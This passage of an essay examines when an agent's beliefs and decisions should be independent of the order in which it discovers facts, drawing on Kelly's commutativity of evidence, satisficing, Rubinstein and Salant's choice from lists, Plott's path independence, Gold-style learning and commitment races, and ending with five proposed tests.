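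The limits for undecidable sentences may also depend on the order. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities of simple sentences stay further from 0% and 100% than those of complex ones might, but their theorems don't fix the values. An inductor could settle on 60% for "PA is consistent" if it sees theorems in one order and 90% if it sees them in another, without violating any of these guarantees. Eisenstat's agent has a stronger guarantee, because its limit is the same in every order even for undecidable sentences.

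### Acting on the first proof found

An agent that acts on the first proof it finds satisfies the monotonicity condition as long as it is only searching. In the travel example, proving that the train arrives by noon doesn't cancel the proof that the coach does too. But the agent's rule for acting is "if you have proved that a journey is good enough *and you haven't left yet*, take it". Taking the train makes the second part false, which stops the agent from taking the coach, just as applying one default about Nixon blocks the other.

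The rule therefore breaks confluence. From the owner's home, one step leads to the train and another to the coach, and no later steps lead from both to a common state. A fair search doesn't help, and neither does termination, since the program stops in either case. Local confluence also fails, so no version of Newman's lemma applies.

Beliefs that don't depend on order aren't enough to prevent this. Suppose an agent updates on the scarves by Bayesian conditioning and bets on blue as soon as its probability reaches 75%. If it first learns that the scarf isn't green wool, seven of the nine remaining scarves are blue, so the probability is 78% and it bets. If it first learns that the scarf isn't blue wool, the probability is 50%, then 60% once it learns the other fact, so it never bets. The agent ends up at 60% in either order, but in the first it has already placed a bet.

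All these conditions also assume that the facts and rules are the same in every order, so even a monotone and confluent procedure isn't protected from self-fulfilling effects.

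## When should a decision not depend on the path of reasoning?

Proving that a procedure is confluent doesn't show that it should be. The travel program, for example, isn't confluent, but its owner may be happy with either the train or the coach. Dependence on order is a fault when it leads an agent to believe something its evidence doesn't support, or when it harms the agent more than avoiding it would.

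### The case for invariance

The argument for making decisions independent of the order of discovery is that this order is often no evidence about which action is better. For example, the train doesn't get faster if the program looks it up first. Suppose an agent takes action a after discovering a set of facts in one order, and action b after discovering the same facts in another. If a is better, the agent would do at least as well by always taking a, and would do better whenever the second order came up. This argument doesn't apply if the two actions are equally good, and it ignores the effort of finding out which is better.

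A second premise is that whoever controls the order can control the choice. If a coach company gets its timetable to the top of the travel program's list, it sells a ticket to every owner its coach can get to the airport by noon. Language models showed the same weakness in the shuffling experiments. But shuffling the list at random takes control away from the company, even though the choice still depends on the order. So this premise supports protecting the order from manipulation as much as it supports removing the order's influence.

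The third premise is that copies of one agent should not make different decisions by accident. Suppose a couple live in different towns, hope to travel the last stretch together, and each leave the booking to a copy of the program. If one copy looks up trains first and the other looks up coaches first, they will book different journeys and the couple won't meet, although both people would have been happy with either journey. In this case, the copies have to make the same choice even between equally good options. Karl's chicken-rule players also failed to cooperate because of a difference in order, and they would have cooperated with exact copies of themselves.

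### Beliefs and the order of evidence

The case that order should not matter is stronger for beliefs than for actions. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly imagines someone who consults two equally reliable authorities, one of whom says a hypothesis is true and the other that it is false. A dogmatist believes the first authority, infers that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading, and dismisses the second. His belief then depends on whom he asked first, perhaps only because that person's office was closer.

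Kelly considers this unreasonable because it violates the Commutativity of Evidence Principle. Under this principle, to the extent that reasonable belief depends on a person's total evidence, the order in which they acquired it makes no difference.

Even open-minded people can violate the principle. *The commutativity of evidence* applies it to the view that we should move our opinion towards that of an equally competent person who disagrees. Suppose Ann is 80% confident of something and meets two such people, who are 40% and 20% confident. If she averages her current confidence with theirs one person at a time, she goes from 80% to 60% and then to 40%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she goes from 80% to 50% and then to 45%. The order would not matter if she remembered all three original opinions and averaged them, which gives about 47%.

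Kelly also discusses a case in which order seems to matter legitimately. Somebody reads two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. If she reads the favourable study first, she comes to believe in deterrence, so she looks harder for other explanations of the unfavourable study and may find a good one. If she reads them in the opposite order, she may instead find a good explanation of the favourable study. In both cases she has read the same two studies, but she can end up with different beliefs.

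In Kelly's view, this doesn't violate the principle. How strongly a study supports a hypothesis depends partly on which alternative explanations we know of, so those explanations count as evidence in a broad sense. The reader therefore has different evidence in the two cases. If she had the same studies and knew of the same alternative explanations in both, she ought to believe the same thing, whatever order they came in.

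This defence makes the principle easy to satisfy. If everything an agent has thought of counts as evidence, two agents that reasoned in different orders will rarely have the same evidence, and the principle will rarely apply to them. But Kelly requires more of people who know that they look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. They know which way their evidence is probably skewed, so they should be less confident in the views they happened to form first.

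Hedden reaches a similar conclusion in *Time-Slice Rationality* from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a woman steps into a machine in New York that destroys her body and creates an exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as her. Hedden argues that we don't need to settle this to know what each duplicate should believe, because that depends only on the evidence the duplicate has now.

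Hedden therefore holds that what a person ought to believe at a given time doesn't depend directly on what they believed at other times. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view. If two orders of discovery leave an agent in exactly the same state, the agent ought to have the same beliefs after both. The order can still matter indirectly, for instance because the agent remembers it or it affected what the agent noticed.

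Actions are harder to separate from the past. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one rule that connects different times, that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. If a traveller decided yesterday to take the train, the sensible next step is to look up the platform, not to compare the train and the coach again. The earlier decision gives the traveller a reason to stay with the train even if the coach would have been just as good.

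### Stopping at good enough

An agent with limited time has to stop searching at some point, and that point may depend on what it found first. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described people as taking the first option that is good enough, a rule he later called "satisficing". Sometimes this rule serves the agent as well as any other would.

Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and getting an offer costs her $2 worth of time. If her best offer so far is r, one more offer will improve on it by an average of

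> (100 − r)² / 200

dollars. This equals $2 when r is 80, so she should take the first offer of at least $80. On average she will need five offers and sell for $90, which leaves her $80 after costs. If she collected twenty offers and took the best, she would sell for about $95 on average but have only $55 left.

Her choice of buyer depends on who called first, and making it independent of the order would cost her money. But her average of $80 assumes that the offers come in random order, and someone who controlled the order could put thirty low offers first.

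Stopping early doesn't justify believing that the search is complete. If the seller accepts $84, she has no reason to think that nobody would have paid more. Kelly makes a similar distinction. How long to spend examining an argument is a practical question that may depend on whether we have a flight to catch, but how confident we should be in the conclusion normally depends on the evidence.

An agent may also have all the facts but be unable to combine them. In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) model people who can think about and connect only a limited number of pieces of information at once. Someone deciding whether to refinance a mortgage might know every relevant fact and still not see what those facts imply. If such a person learned the same facts in two different orders, they might connect different facts each time, so it may be too strong to say that they had the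 same evidence in both cases.

### What a list may decide

If two options are equally good, choosing the first one on the list does no harm. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, prove a theorem that shows exactly how much influence this leaves to the order. Their agent sees a finite list of different options and picks one. They consider two conditions:

- **Partition independence.** If we cut the list in two, let the agent choose from each part, and then let it choose between the two winners in the same order, it picks the same option as from the whole list.
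- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If we delete an option that the agent didn't choose, its choice stays the same.

Rubinstein and Salant show that the two conditions are equivalent, and that any agent meeting them behaves as if it ranked the options, possibly with ties, and chose the best one on the list. If several options tie for best, it chooses either the first or the last of them. This rule can differ between groups of tied options but stays the same within each group.

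The proof recovers the ranking from choices between pairs:

1. Offer the agent a and b in both orders. If it picks a both times, rank a above b. If it picks whichever comes first both times, or whichever comes last both times, call them tied.
2. These comparisons fit together. Suppose a ranks above b, and b above c. From the list a, b, c, the agent picks a, since b wins the second part and a beats b. Deleting b changes nothing, so it picks a from the list a, c. The same argument works for the reversed list, so a ranks above c.
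3. In a longer list, the agent's choice must rank at least as high as every other option, because we could delete all the others without changing it. Deleting everything below the top rank leaves only tied options, and the agent takes the first or the last of these.

A satisficer meets both conditions. It treats all satisfactory options as tied and takes the first of them. If none is satisfactory, it takes the last option on the list.

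The theorem is about how the agent behaves, so options it treats as tied may not be equally good for its owner. The travel program treats the ten o'clock train and the eleven o'clock coach as equal, but its owner might prefer an extra hour at the airport. The order of discovery is harmless only if the options are equal by the owner's standard. Otherwise, a satisficer can lose as much as the difference between the best option and the worst one it would accept.

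Some agents fail the conditions. Suppose an agent keeps its current option unless a new one is worth over $2 more. Given options worth $10, $12 and $13, in that order, it rejects the $12 option, then switches to the $13 one. If we delete the $10 option, which it didn't choose, the agent starts with the $12 option and stays there. No ranking with ties can explain this, and the agent loses a dollar because of the order.

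### Choosing in stages

Partition independence adapts an older idea to lists. In 1973 the economist Charles Plott proposed a condition called path independence for choices made in stages. Let C(A) be the set of acceptable options in A. Then for all sets A and B,

> C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

In other words, if an agent divides the options into groups, shortlists the acceptable ones in each group, and chooses from the combined shortlist, the division won't affect the result.

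An agent's choice can be independent of the order of a list and still fail this condition. Suppose a traveller always takes the second-cheapest journey. If the journeys cost $10, $20, $30 and $40, he takes the $20 one, whatever order they are listed in. But suppose the trains cost $10 and $20, the coaches cost $30 and $40, and he first chooses one journey from each group. His shortlist is then the $20 train and the $40 coach, and he takes the coach because it is the second-cheapest of the two.

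If the agent always picks exactly one option, path independence requires it to follow a single ranking without ties. A rule that can pick several options doesn't have to. For example, a traveller could shortlist the cheapest and the fastest journey. This is path independent because the cheapest journey overall is also the cheapest in any group that includes it, and the same is true of the fastest. But the shortlist doesn't follow a single ranking. A journey of medium price and speed is shortlisted when its only rival is cheaper and slower, but drops out when a more expensive, faster one is added.

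An agent can compare options in stages and still be path independent, but only if no early stage discards an option that might have affected the final choice. Runoff, the method that made language models' choices independent of the order of options, can still drop the right answer in its first step.

### When the order is informative

An option's position is sometimes evidence of its quality. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a search engine that lists the most popular or relevant results first. A person who trusts the search engine has good reason to prefer the first result, and to change that preference if someone shuffled the results.

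This is compatible with the Commutativity of Evidence Principle, because "the search engine put this first" is also a fact, and the agent should give it the same weight whether it learns it before or after reading the result. The agent should not give the first result extra weight without a reason to think that the order is informative. Garrabrant's conjecture that much shorter proofs mark genuine consequences was an attempt to find such a reason for searches that check short proofs first, but it was false.

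Some results about learning appear to show that ignoring order can limit what a learner can learn. In Gold's model of language learning, a learner reads sentences one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct grammar. A learner is "set-driven" if its guess depends only on which sentences it has seen, not on their order or how often each has appeared. In the 1980s Gisela Schäfer-Richter and Mark Fulk independently proved that set-driven computer programs can't learn some collections of languages that other programs can.

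A set-driven learner, whose guesses depend only on which sentences it has seen, can learn less than an unrestricted one because it ignores time. Once it has seen every sentence of a finite language, the set stops changing, so it has to repeat the same guess forever, even if a longer calculation would have improved it. If its guess can also depend on the number of sentences it has read, counting repetitions, it can use that number as a clock and continue the calculation. Schäfer-Richter and Fulk showed that such learners can learn everything that unrestricted ones can, although the order of the sentences still has no effect on their guesses. These results are therefore a reason to let an agent think for longer about the same facts, and they don't count against making its decisions independent of the order in which it learned them.

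### Learning a fact too early

In the cases so far, learning a true fact early has at worst distracted the agent or made it stop. But when other agents can predict what the agent will do, just knowing the fact can put it at a disadvantage.

In the game of Chicken, two players each choose to be aggressive or to yield. Suppose each gets 2 if both yield and 0 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. A player who learns that the other is committed to aggression does best by yielding. Each player therefore has an incentive to commit to aggression first, and to avoid finding out what the other has done before committing. Decision theorists call this a commitment race. If both players commit to aggression before learning about each other, both get 0.

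The race can happen in what decision theorists call logical time, rather than clock time. An agent that can work out what another will do and respond to it is later in logical time. For an agent that searches for proofs, a simple version of logical time is the point at which the search proves a statement, so a different search order puts the same facts in a different sequence. An agent that wants to predict another tries to be later, but in Chicken it can be better to be earlier.

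*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* illustrates the same conflict with a digit of pi. Suppose a reliable predictor will ask an agent for $100 if the trillionth digit is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor will give the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid in the even case. Before calculating the digit, the agent considers both cases equally likely. A policy of paying is then worth

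> ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450.

If the agent calculates that the digit is even before making a commitment, paying would lose it $100 and gain it nothing. An agent that does what seems best at each moment will therefore refuse to pay in that case, but will commit to paying if it gets the offer before calculating the digit.

An updateless agent pays in both cases. It follows the policy that looked best before it knew the digit, so its action doesn't depend on when it calculates the digit. This is a strong form of invariance, but the agent's choice of policy still depends on what it knows when it chooses.

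*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes this difficulty for an agent based on logical induction. The agent reasons briefly, uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy for how to use whatever it learns later, and then reasons for much longer. Its beliefs may be absurd if it chooses too early, but it may already know the digit if it chooses too late. The post offers no principled way to find the right moment.

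According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, it doesn't work for an agent to learn everything and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on all the facts, and a rival could exploit this. If the decision doesn't depend on them, the agent is just following a policy it chose earlier.

In a comment under that post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. The post's author agrees, but replies that the earlier self still has to decide which later actions may depend on which facts. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently, and may end up in conflict.

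Another commenter suggests a compromise: an agent could be updateless about its observations but always use the results of its own calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But it would refuse to pay once it knew that the digit of pi was even, so it would lose the chance of getting $1,000 from a predictor that foresaw this. The commenter thinks this loss is acceptable because such offers are probably rare. The author replies that bargaining can create the same problem and that other agents may not accept the same restriction.

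A policy can also make it pointless to commit first. In Yudkowsky's example, two agents have to agree on how to divide $10, or neither gets anything. Suppose an agent considers $5 each fair and the other demands $6. If the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the other agent gets slightly less than $5 on average by demanding $6, so committing to that demand early doesn't help. The drawback is that even when the other agent sincerely believes $6 is fair, they will both get nothing about one time in six.

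Other proposals let agents revise early commitments. Under *open-minded updatelessness*, an agent reconsiders a commitment when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. It revises its starting beliefs to include that possibility and asks what it would have committed to then. This should help an agent that committed in ignorance, but it must still choose its commitments based on what it knows at the time.

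*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that agents could avoid influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might prevent a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Commitment races remain an open problem, and there is no known rule for how much an agent should learn before it commits.

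### Five cases

Once an agent has completed its search, it should reach the same beliefs and take the same action regardless of the order in which it found the facts. A tester can check this by fixing the rule for breaking ties, shuffling the facts and treating any change in beliefs or action as a fault. If the agent chooses partly at random, the tester also needs to repeat the same order several times, as Jiang and Zhai did with language models. If the agent reasons about its own code, changing its search order creates a different agent, so the tester has to run both versions in the same world and compare their payoffs as well as their answers.

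We can't reasonably require an agent under a deadline to take the same action for every order of discovery. Its confidence should reflect how much it has left unchecked, and a bad order should reduce its payoff less as it gets more time. We can test this by running the agent in many orders with several time limits and measuring how much its payoffs vary. If the variation doesn't shrink as the limit increases, the agent has some problem that extra time won't solve. The solver Z3 had such a problem when it reached its depth limit in one order and reported "unknown".

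When options are tied, the agent may choose different ones in different orders as long as they have the same value, unless copies of the agent need to match. The tester should first confirm the tie by comparing the payoffs of the actions chosen in different orders. Deleting options that the agent didn't choose should also leave its choice unchanged. If the options arrive in random order, Rubinstein and Salant's results provide a test that doesn't require a record of that order. An agent meets their conditions exactly when removing some options never makes it less likely to choose any of those that remain. The agent that switches only for more than $2 extra fails this test, because it picks the $13 option two thirds of the time from all three options but only half the time after the $10 option is removed.

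If the order is informative, the agent's beliefs and actions may depend on it, but only to the extent that the agent has reason to trust it. To test this, we can give an agent the same list in two orders and tell it that an expert ranked the options, then repeat the test and tell it that we shuffled them. The order may affect the agent's choice in the first test, but in the second it should matter only when options are tied.

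When a rival reasons about the agent, we can still require that the agent's beliefs about ordinary facts, such as a digit of pi, don't depend on the order in which it found its evidence. The agent's action may reasonably depend on who committed first, but the rival's payoff should not, because a rival that earns more by committing earlier has a reason to rush to commit first. A tester can have the same rival commit before the agent chooses its policy in some games and afterwards in others, and compare what the rival earns. The tester can also vary how long the agent thinks before it commits. If the agent earns less after thinking for longer, it may have learned something that weakened its position.
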